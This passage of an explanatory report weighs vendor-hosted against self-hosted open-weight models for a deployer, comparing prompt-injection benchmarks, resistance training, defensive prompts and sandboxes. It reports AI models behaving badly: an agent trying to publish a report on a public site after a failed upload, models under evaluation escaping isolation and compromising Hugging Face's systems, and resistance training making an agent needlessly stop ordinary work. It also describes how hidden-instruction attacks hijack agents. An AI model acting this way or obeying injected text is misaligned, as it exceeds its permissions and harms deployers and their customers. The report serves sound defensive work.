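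The vendor's experience is also hard to replace. The retailer could hire one or two people to read its alerts, but they might see only a few serious attacks a year. A vendor's investigators compare cases from thousands of customers and can ask other AI companies what they have seen. A company that hosts open-weight models could do similar work across its own customers if it kept their prompts and answers.

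### Fixing a model after release

A vendor that hosts its own model can also fix a weakness for all its customers at once. When Google's filters made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse risky biology questions more often, deployers got the extra protection without installing anything.

A flaw in downloaded weights remains in each deployer's copy until that deployer fixes or replaces it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't contact everyone who has the old one, and people may have passed on modified copies. Kim quotes a survey by Casper and colleagues, who warn that open-weight models can "spread irreversibly".

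Suppose researchers discover that a certain phrase makes the retailer's model obey any instruction in an attachment. The retailer first has to hear about it, which means someone on its staff has to follow the developer's release notes and the security advisories for the guard model and the software that runs both models. With a vendor's service, the vendor does most of this reading.

The retailer then has to find out whether it is affected, which is easy only if it has kept a record of its versions. The record should identify the exact weights file by its checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. It should also list the numerical precision, any fine-tuning, the guard model and its threshold, and the standing instructions in the harness. Without such a record, a company with copies of a model on several servers may fix most of them and forget one.

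The retailer can apply a temporary fix without waiting for new weights. It can filter out emails that contain the phrase, or remove the agent's access to refunds and customer records. Either could take less than an hour, and a self-hoster needs no one's permission. The attacker may find a different phrase, though, so the retailer still needs a corrected model.

Replacing the weights can take much longer. If the retailer fine-tuned the old version on its own emails, it has to repeat that training on the new one. It also has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else, which it can do with a regression test that runs both versions on the same tasks. For the retailer, these would include ordinary orders, refund requests, harmful requests and emails with hidden instructions.

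The set has to be fairly large. Suppose the old version refuses 90% of 200 harmful requests and the new one refuses 85%. If the retailer treats the two runs as independent samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 6.5 percentage points, so the new version may be no worse. With 1,000 requests the margin falls to about 3 points, and a drop of 5 points would be a good reason to delay the switch.

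Even a good test will miss some problems, so the retailer can send 5% of its emails to the new version at first and watch for complaints, keeping the old weights and settings ready in case it has to roll back. Rolling back would also restore the original flaw, so the temporary fix should stay in place until the new version has proven reliable.

The host of an open-weight service can install the corrected weights for all its customers. They avoid most of this work, but they still need to run the regression test and should find out whether the host announces changes in advance.

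### What deployers gain by holding the weights

Central control has a drawback for customers, because a vendor can make a model worse as easily as it can improve it. A deployer that approved GPT-5.5 based on its first BioTIER result would not have known that the model's refusals fell within weeks. A hospital that tests a self-hosted model in March can run the same model in December, with its strengths and flaws unchanged.

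A vendor can also lose the right to offer a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for every customer.

*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 19 days. Anthropic restored its own services on July 1 with new safeguards, while customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms waited longer. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a company that had tested one of them as a replacement could have kept working.

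An order of this kind cannot switch off weights that a deployer already has on its own machines. A deployer can get most of this benefit without giving up its vendor if it uses the closed model day to day, keeps a tested open-weight model ready for emergencies, and maintains the safeguards for both.

Privacy is harder to get while staying with a vendor. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they cannot alter records each review. A law firm may be unable to accept even that. Self-hosting avoids such reviews, but the firm must then protect and eventually delete the confidential material in its own monitoring logs.

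### Customers whose vendors already see less

Many large customers already have contracts that limit what the vendor keeps. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the vendor does not store prompts or answers after processing a request, with some exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

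Zero-data-retention agreements rule out most of the pattern-finding that makes a vendor's monitoring valuable. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. A bank with such an agreement still has the vendor's classifiers, and the vendor can still suspend its account. But if an employee spread a harmful project over 50 innocent-looking conversations, OpenAI would have no stored text it could use to connect them. If the bank moved to a model on its own servers, it would lose the classifiers but little monitoring across conversations.

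OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all of a customer's content out of the logs OpenAI searches for abuse. Both arrangements require OpenAI's approval, which a small retailer can't assume it would get.

Buying a closed model through a cloud company can have a similar effect. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company handles the customer's data and keeps any stored text. The monitoring that a Bedrock customer loses by switching to self-hosting is therefore mostly Amazon's.

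The most capable models are the main exception to zero retention. Many customers in regulated industries found Anthropic's 30-day storage rule hard to accept. Anthropic's terms in November let eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications for a limited time. Anthropic's classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to that traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

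Anthropic is replacing the exemption with a system described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of these conversations for serious misuse and stolen credentials and alerts the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI also receives the type and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

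A bank that uses Anthropic's system already stores its own logs and investigates its own alerts. If it moves to an open-weight model, it will have to replace the software that finds patterns of misuse, and it will lose whatever Anthropic has learned from attacks on other customers. The lamp retailer, on a vendor's standard terms, has left all of this to the vendor, so it would lose more monitoring than the bank and has fewer people who could rebuild it.

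## How well open models resist prompt injection

Monitoring can catch an attacker who keeps trying, but whether the hidden line in the courier's report works depends on the model's training and on what the harness lets the agent do. The switch replaces the model, and models differ greatly in how often they follow instructions hidden in the material they read.

### Why models follow instructions in their data

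At each step of a task, the harness sends the model text that mixes the retailer's instructions with outside material. Special marker tokens label the source of each part, but nothing else separates them (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). The model processes every token through the same attention mechanism, so any part of the text can influence what it writes next. The model has to learn in training to treat each part according to its label.

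CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes agent hijacking as a new form of an old security problem. When a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data, an attacker can supply data that the system treats as a command.

An attacker can also make the labels less effective by writing the injected text in a user's style. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research on the internal activity of models, which found that they represent such text as user text even when the markers label it as a tool result.

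The retailer can't solve the problem by training its agent to ignore every instruction it reads. A courier's report may say that a replacement request must quote the claim number, and to help the customer, the agent has to follow that instruction while ignoring the white text two lines below. Both instructions come from outside the retailer, but only the first serves the task the retailer gave the agent.

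### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The simplest way to measure resistance is to run a fixed list of known attacks, but developers can train against such a list, so a good score may mean only that the attacks are old. In 2025, CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, banking, travel and chat tools. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of the office scenarios. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the user tasks to develop new attacks against that model, and tested them on others. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

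A test with fixed attacks can also hide most of the difference between two models. Damianakis and Psounis compared the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B with Anthropic's small closed model, Claude Haiku 5.5. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 10.4% of 949 scenarios on Qwen and 4.1% of 97 scenarios on Haiku. They then ran several adaptive attackers. The best one succeeded in 84.1% of the scenarios on Qwen, while none succeeded in more than 6.2% on Haiku.

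The ratio between the two models therefore grew from about 2.5 to nearly 14. The Haiku figures are imprecise, since 4.1% is four scenarios and 6.2% is six. The attackers were also fairly weak by current standards. Damianakis and Psounis used Qwen3.6-35B itself to write their own system's attacks, and a stronger model might have found more weaknesses in Haiku, though this one was already strong enough to succeed against Qwen.

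### Google DeepMind's test of current models

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested newer and larger open-weight models. They created 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools from two unrelated fields, but the user's request needs tools from only one. In one scenario, the user asks for a tutoring session, and text in the final booking result is meant to make the agent record blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attack counts as successful only if the agent calls that tool with almost exactly the values the attacker wanted.

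Sixteen AI agents carried out the attack, receiving the result of each try and sharing notes. Each agent had up to 20 tries per scenario, or 320 in total. A model counted as resisting a scenario only if every try failed. The table shows the share of scenarios resisted when the agents used a weaker model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and when they used Google's strongest, Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Weights | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 320 tries |
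|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 6% | 1% | 1% |

The gap between Argon and the open-weight models comes from their weights, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the classifiers and other injection defences that Google runs around Gemini. They accessed the open-weight models through hosting companies, and any filter a host applied could only have improved those models' scores. A retailer that switched from Argon to Kimi K3 would lose Argon's extra resistance to injection even if it rebuilt all the defences the vendor runs around the model.

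A small business is unlikely to face 16 coordinated agents running Google's best model, so the results for the weaker attacker are more relevant to it. Argon resisted that attacker in every scenario, while the open-weight models resisted it in fewer than one in ten.

Kurakin and colleagues all work for Google, whose model came first. They also used Gemini to write the scenarios and to run the attacks in the table. This could have helped Gemini's scores, because Google may have trained Argon against similar attackers, or hurt them, because the attackers had built their list of strategies by attacking an older Gemini model. When the three open-weight models were used as attackers, Argon still resisted in at least 96% of the scenarios over 150 tries. Kurakin and colleagues did not report how the open-weight models fared against attackers other than Gemini. Some independent evidence is available.

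### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, worked with several AI developers and the American and British government institutes to invite the public to attack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, the attacker uses a fake marketing email to try to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

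In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it did its damage and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer, because Dziemian and colleagues wanted to count the attacks that a user would miss. If a customer-service agent reports "I have also sent your customer list to this address", its owner can see that something went wrong.

Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. The rate against the open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario in which those models were tested, but broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37. The organisers hid the models' names and had vendors turn off their filters, so these differences also come from the weights.

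Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The success rates also depend on who took part, since the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. The ranking of the models is better evidence than the success rates.

### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 30% on Kimi K2 and 53% on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. Two closed models did nearly as badly as Qwen, as 51% of the attacks succeeded on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

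Attacks that worked on strong models were far more likely to work on weak ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Switching to a less resistant model exposes a deployer to more attacks. An attacker who has spent weeks on an attack against a leading vendor's model can try it on the deployer without knowing which model the deployer runs, and it will probably work at least as well on the replacement. Most attacks developed against weaker models fail against the stronger one.

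Practising attacks on a free copy of an open model is most useful against deployers that run a related model. Hofer and colleagues developed attacks on Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model. The same attacks worked 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How GLM passed one test and failed another

Government testers have also found open-weight models easier to hijack. In September 2025, NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details, all in a simulated environment.

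By July 2026, CAISI had a more encouraging result for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was never hijacked in its tests. For each combination of model, attacker's goal and document type, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks and tried it on new scenarios. Four months later, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, resisted attacks in only 1% of Google DeepMind's scenarios.

The type of attack explains much of this contrast. CAISI's 31 attacks were public and fixed, so Z.ai could have trained against them. When CAISI used an automated attacker that adapted to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more tries than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. That test covered only one attack goal and five runs. The American models also had their vendors' classifiers on, so the test does not show how much of the difference came from training.

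The scoring also differed. CAISI measured how often a single chosen attack worked across many scenarios, while Google DeepMind counted a model as failing a scenario if any of 320 tries worked. A model can therefore do well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

The attacker's goals probably affected the results too. CAISI's goals were malicious, and a model may refuse to run malware even after it has treated an outsider's text as an instruction. Google DeepMind deliberately chose harmless goals, such as recording somebody's heart rate, so that refusal training would not block the attacks. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests but is poor at distinguishing whose instructions to follow would therefore pass CAISI's fixed test and fail Google DeepMind's.

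Gemini 3.6 Flash showed a similar contrast. It resisted 1% of Google DeepMind's own scenarios, but Kurakin and colleagues also attacked it in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, where most of the attacker's goals are openly malicious. This time Google's outer defences were on, and the attacker, GLM-5.3, succeeded in only six scenarios with up to 25 tries.

An attacker could realistically pursue either kind of goal against the retailer. A well-trained model might refuse to send the customer list to a stranger because the instruction looks like theft, but an instruction to refund order 4471 looks like the agent's normal work. Google DeepMind's results are the better guide to refund fraud, and they are much worse for open-weight models.

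### Is openness the cause?

In the tests of current models against adaptive attackers, no open-weight model did as well as the best closed ones. The results within each group suggest that this gap has causes other than the release of the weights.

Closed models differ from one another as much as they differ from open ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash did no better than the three open-weight models against Google DeepMind's strongest attacker. The least resistant model in the Gray Swan competition was closed. The reused attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Google's next generation, Gemini 3 Pro, down from 45%. Google kept the weights private throughout, so the improvement must come from how it built the newer models.

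Open-weight models also differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) ran the same fixed AgentDojo attacks on three of them. The attacks worked in 39.5% of scenarios on Google's Gemma-4-12B, 11.7% on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and 5.8% on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

Open and closed models resist attacks about equally well on average in a benchmark of agents that work through a computer's command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, with 56 kinds of malicious instruction hidden in places such as file names, settings and program output. The share of runs that an attack compromised ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, and averaged 20.2% for the seven open-weight models and 19.2% for the twelve closed ones.

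Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, a closed model, had the highest rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that as resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short. The closed models' average rises to 20.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 is excluded. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models had rates of 13.8% and 18.7%, while its four closed Gemini models ranged from 17.6% to 41.9%.

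INFUSE does not overturn the other results, because its attacks did not adapt, its open-weight models were small and mostly old, and it included no model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. But if openness itself made models easy to hijack, INFUSE should have shown some of that effect.

A model's size explains little about its resistance to prompt injection. In INFUSE, the larger of two Llama models and the larger of two Gemma models were more resistant, but for Qwen the smaller model was. Hofer and colleagues' reused attacks worked nearly as often on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as on one with 32 billion. General ability is also a poor guide to resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, but attempts against Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*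 also concludes from the Gray Swan data that resistance does not consistently rise with capability.

Some published comparisons pair a very small open-weight model with a leading closed one. Hofer and colleagues' best attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 5% on GPT-5. Few deployers would replace GPT-5 with a 4-billion-parameter model, so this ninefold difference overstates the protection most would lose.

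Most of the gap is probably due to how developers train their models. Dziemian and colleagues hold this view because attack success rates varied widely among models of similar general ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have built systems that attack their own models and have used the results in training. A company can do this as easily before publishing a model's weights as before launching a service.

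Openness does help attackers somewhat. As with guard models, they can practice in private on an exact copy of the retailer's model, and they can read the model's reasoning, which vendors usually hide. In Google DeepMind's tests, the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted fell from 73% to 61% when one attacker was allowed to see its reasoning.

Direct access to a model's weights has helped attackers less than one might expect. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks using the internal calculations of Qwen3-4B succeeded up to 24% of the time, while attacks using only its answers succeeded up to 45% of the time. Choosing changes to an attack at random worked about as well as calculating them from the weights. The main benefit of downloading a model is probably that attackers can practice on it privately and without limit.

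None of the adaptive tests includes a current open-weight model from OpenAI or another American developer that invests heavily in safety training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused risky biology questions far more often than the Chinese models did. It might also resist injection better, but a deployer considering it would have to test that.

### What small differences add up to

A success rate of 0.5% sounds negligible, and 4.8% sounds tolerable. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

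1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 22% at Opus 4.5's rate (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and 91% at Kimi K2's (1 − 0.952⁵⁰). An attacker would need about 138 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against Opus 4.5, and about 14 against Kimi K2. The retailer in the earlier example received ten attacks a month, so it would reach 50 in five months.

Real attempts are not independent. If a model ignores an email the first time, it will probably ignore most of 50 further copies. Some goals are also much harder to achieve than others. CAISI's 2025 experiments used five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. If every attempt had that chance regardless of the goal, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the average success rate rose only to 80%. Repetition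 helps an attacker far less when a goal is nearly impossible to achieve with the targeted agent.

Hofer and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5. Two attack methods had almost the same success rate per attempt, 4.5% and 4.7%. Over four runs, one broke about 14% of the task pairs because it kept succeeding on the same few, while the other spread its successes more widely and broke 30%. A deployer can't tell from the rate per attempt alone how many of its tasks are vulnerable.

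An attacker who learns from failure can also do better than the formula predicts. Against Google DeepMind's strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of scenarios after 150 tries. At a constant rate of loss, it would have resisted about 74% after 320 tries, but it resisted 66%. The test had only 100 scenarios, so chance could explain some of the difference. Even so, attackers that share what they learn are likely to improve.

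The formula's 22% and 91% are therefore rough illustrations. The average number of successes is easier to defend because it doesn't require the attempts to be independent. At the competition's rates, 50 attempts would average 0.25 successes against Opus 4.5 and 2.4 against Kimi K2. Both averages should be lower for a real retailer, because most attackers know less about their target than the competitors did. Successes may also be clustered, with months of none followed by several from one good attack.

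### Changes to the prompt, the settings and the harness

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the agent's standing instructions. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on attacks and tasks they had chosen because agents did badly on them. Explicit instructions to ignore commands found in files and tool results cut the average share of compromised runs from 58.2% to 14.3% across five models. Labelling the start and end of each piece of outside text cut it to 25.7%. Two general-purpose guard models left it at about 44%.

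The warning affected ordinary work unpredictably. Under attack, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed many more of its users' tasks with the warning than without it, while Gemma-3-12B's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points.

Defensive prompts do not always work so well. On Gemma-4-12B, Dhouib and colleagues found that repeating the user's task after the untrusted text reduced the attack success rate only from 39.5% to 34.1%. Marking the untrusted text instead raised the rate slightly, to 43.9%. Nguyen and colleagues tested a different prompt, a warning, on different models and tasks. All the attacks were fixed, but an attacker who can try attacks beforehand will look for wording that gets past the warning. The retailer should still add a warning, since it costs almost nothing, and then measure whether it helps.

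Deployers can also lose some resistance to prompt injection by turning off a model's reasoning. Kimi K2 was vulnerable to 30% of the reused competition attacks when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not. Hofer and colleagues saw a similar small difference between two versions of the largest Qwen model. Turning off reasoning is a common way to save tokens, so a company that switched models to cut costs may be tempted to do it.

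The harness changes results even when the model stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 cases in which an attack had worked in their simple test harness, this time using two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The attack worked again in only 102. Some of the others would have failed even in the original harness, because the same attack on the same model doesn't always succeed. But the drop is large enough that a published success rate may be far from what a deployer sees, so the retailer needs to test the new model in its own harness.

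### Training a model to resist

A deployer who holds a model's weights can train it further to resist prompt injection, which customers of a closed model can rarely do. The usual method starts with a conversation in which a tool result contains an injection. The developer prepares two responses, one that continues the user's task and one that follows the injected instructions, then trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely.

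Meta used this approach to produce SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model designed to resist injection. It was one of 13 targets in the Gray Swan competition but did not stand out. The reused set contains 217 successful attacks on it, at most nine per scenario, so participants must have broken it in at least 25 scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis report that adaptive attackers later broke it too.

One paper suggests that narrow training is part of the problem. An earlier version of SecAlign was trained on two simple types of attack, and a model that has learned to recognise two patterns may fail to resist a third. In another study the paper describes, adding more attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic also found that training Claude to recognise injections in tool results made early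 versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted.

The training can also make an agent too cautious. Dhouib and colleagues describe a user who told an agent to change a password without further help. The process sent a verification code to an inbox the agent could read. The original model fetched the code and finished the job, but after resistance training it stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had repeatedly penalized acting on instructions in tool results and seldom rewarded it, so the model became less likely to act on legitimate ones.

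Their method, RAISED, is meant to avoid this by using the original model as the teacher, so it needs no outside examples. The model first writes small tasks, each with working tools and a program that checks whether the task succeeded. Many of these tasks require the model to follow a legitimate instruction in a tool result. The model then solves the tasks and, in a separate step, writes injections to hide in the tool results.

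A copy of the model, the student, then sees each solved task in its clean form or with the injections added. In both cases, training pushes the student to give the same probabilities for the next token as the original model gave on the clean form. The quantity that training reduces is

Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the original model's set of probabilities for token i after reading the clean text, and pᵢ is the student's set after reading the clean or injected text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far pᵢ is from qᵢ and is zero when they match.

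Suppose the original model has a 90% probability of looking up the order when it reads the courier's clean report. Adding the white text lowers that to 30% and raises the probability of sending the customer list to 60%. Training the student on the injected report moves its probability of doing the lookup back towards 90%. Training it on the clean report as well keeps the probability for that report at 90%, so the student isn't trained to distrust reports in general.

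The table gives the share of scenarios in which fixed attacks worked before and after this training. AgentDyn is a newer test in which outside text often contains instructions that the agent should follow.

| Model | AgentDojo, before | AgentDojo, after | AgentDyn, before | AgentDyn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% | 1.0% | 53.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7% | 0.5% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
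| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

The models remained about as useful as before. Without any attack, Gemma completed 83.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84.5% originally. Under attack, it completed 80.5%, up from 64.0%, because injections no longer disrupted its work. Dhouib and colleagues also trained Gemma with the method behind Meta's model. That version resisted AgentDojo's attacks equally well but completed only 77.3% of the tasks, and on AgentDyn its score without attacks fell from 61.7% to 45.6%. However, it did better than the original Gemma on one test of ordinary office work.

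These results are impressive, but all the attacks were fixed. A fixed attack succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B in only 10.4% of scenarios, while adaptive attackers succeeded in most of them, so a 1% success rate on the same kind of test is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker. Dhouib and colleagues present RAISED as an addition to access controls and sandboxes. RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes along with its strengths, because the original is the only teacher.

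A deployer that retrains its model can run its own adaptive test. Damianakis and Psounis have published the code for their attacker, which needs no training and can use an open-weight model to write the attacks. Running all of AgentDojo on Qwen3.6-35B took 29 GPU-hours at the setting that used the least compute and 96 at the most thorough one. At October's H100 rental price, those runs would cost about $80 and $260, if the hardware is comparable. An attacker can run the same code against the public version of the retailer's model, but not against the retrained copy unless the retailer releases or leaks the weights.

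## Sandboxes, permissions and the security of the server

Even a model trained to resist injection will sometimes follow an instruction it should have ignored, and the damage depends on what the harness lets the model do. Limits on the model's actions also matter when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A separate check blocked the attempt.

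### What a harness can limit

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code an agent writes can use any files, credentials and network connections available where it runs. A sandbox restricts all three. With an isolated file system, the agent can see only one working folder. With a network allow-list, it can connect only to the addresses on the list.

Credentials also need limits on how long they last and what they can reach. A short-lived credential expires within minutes, and a narrow one gives access only to the records that a single task requires. The criminals who used a company's stolen key for three weeks could have done much less if it had expired after ten minutes.

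An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person agrees to an action. A log doesn't prevent actions, but it lets the deployer find out what an agent did and undo what can be undone. Gradient Flow's *Your AI bill is a tax on scale* argues that every agent action needs to be logged and that most teams using agents have not built the systems to do this.

### One hidden instruction, with and without limits

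Suppose the retailer's new model follows the white-text instructions in the courier's report. In a set-up with no limits, the agent has a general database login and an email tool that accepts any recipient. The model generates a query for all customer records, and the harness runs it. The model then generates a call to email the file to the attacker's address, and the harness sends it. The model also answers the customer politely about the lamp, so nobody at the retailer has a reason to look further.

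In a set-up with limits, the same request from the same model fails. The harness has no tool for exporting records, only one that looks up a single order. Before the model handles each email, the harness issues a credential that gives access only to the sender's records. If the model tries to look up anyone else's order, the database rejects the request, so the attack fails before the model has any useful data to send.

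The retailer also restricts the email tool so that it can reply only to the sender. This stops the agent from emailing the outside address in the white text, but an attacker who wrote the email would still receive the reply. The narrow database credential is therefore the more important limit. If the agent can also run code, the sandbox needs a network allow-list, because a program can send data out without the email tool. The list should exclude sites where anyone can upload a file. Each refused request goes into the log, where a request for 40,000 customer records is easy to spot.

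An instruction to refund order 4471 is harder to stop because refunds are part of the agent's job. The retailer can restrict refunds to the card used for the purchase, which makes the attack useless to most outsiders, though not to a dishonest customer. It can also limit how much the agent may refund each day without approval. With a $3,000 limit, the attack can cost the retailer at most that much per day until someone notices.

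### Why approval prompts wear out

The retailer's rule that staff must approve refunds works only if they read what they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

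The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for automatic review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is a reason for the retailer to limit how many requests its staff review. If 2% of its 100,000 monthly emails lead to a refund, staff will see about 67 requests a day. If they review only the largest fifth, they will see about 13, and the daily limit will contain the losses on the rest.

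### What Claude Code and Codex provide

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming harnesses, come with the kinds of limits the retailer would have to design for its own agent. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so the boundary holds whatever command the model runs, according to Anthropic. The sandbox therefore restricts a model with poor resistance to injection as much as one with good resistance.

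Codex runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it starts with no network access, can usually write only to the current project, and must ask for approval to go beyond these limits. Its web search normally returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, which makes Codex less likely to read a page that an attacker has just planted.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it limits the shell commands that Claude runs, and its list of allowed network addresses starts empty. Sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer by default, including files that contain passwords, so the user has to name the files to protect. On some systems, Claude Code can keep a password from a command by giving it a placeholder instead. A separate program inserts the real password only when the request goes to an approved address.

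Claude's own file tools and the connectors that link it to outside services such as email also run outside the sandbox. If a retailer built its support agent on Claude Code, used a connector for email and turned on only this sandbox, it would have no protection against the white text. Anthropic offers a way to put the whole program inside one boundary instead.

Some settings weaken the sandbox without much warning. If a required sandbox component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the administrator has configured it to stop. Claude can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Codex has an option that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, which OpenAI does not recommend.

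Both companies also run agents on their own servers. Codex cloud gives each job an isolated container. During set-up, the job can use the network and any passwords it needs to install software. OpenAI then removes the passwords before the agent starts work, so a misled agent cannot leak them. By default, the agent has no internet access while it works.

A deployer that leaves such a service has to build the container, set the network rules and remove passwords itself. Vendor containment can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their isolation from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

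### Which protections survive a change of model

A sandbox is part of the harness, so a deployer that keeps the harness and changes only the model may keep the sandbox. The retailer wrote its own harness and can connect any model to it. A deployer using a vendor's harness has to find out whether the harness accepts other models and which of its checks depend on the vendor.

OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a built-in option that connects Codex to Ollama or LM Studio, two programs that run open-weight models on a user's own computer. The sandbox and the model have separate settings, so switching models should not affect the sandbox. Codex includes a command for testing the sandbox, and running it after the switch takes a few minutes.

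Anthropic does not support using Claude Code with models other than Claude, but people do so through a gateway that passes its requests to another model. agentgateway's *Claude Code*, a guide from one such project, presents the use of other models as the main reason to connect Claude Code to its gateway. The deployer then depends on a setup that Anthropic does not maintain and that an update could break.

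The sandbox runs on the user's machine and does not need a Claude model. Companies can turn it on for all their staff through settings that Anthropic's servers distribute, but Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* states that Claude Code ignores those settings when it connects to a different host. If a company relied on them, its sandbox would revert to the default, which is off. The company can prevent this by putting the same settings in a file on each machine.

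The automatic reviewers are more likely to stop working. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic supports auto mode only with recent Claude models. A session with an unsupported model starts in manual mode, so the user again gets the prompts that people approve without reading. A separate detector scans tool results for injected instructions before Claude reads them, but it runs on Anthropic's servers, so requests sent to a self-hosted model do not get this scan.

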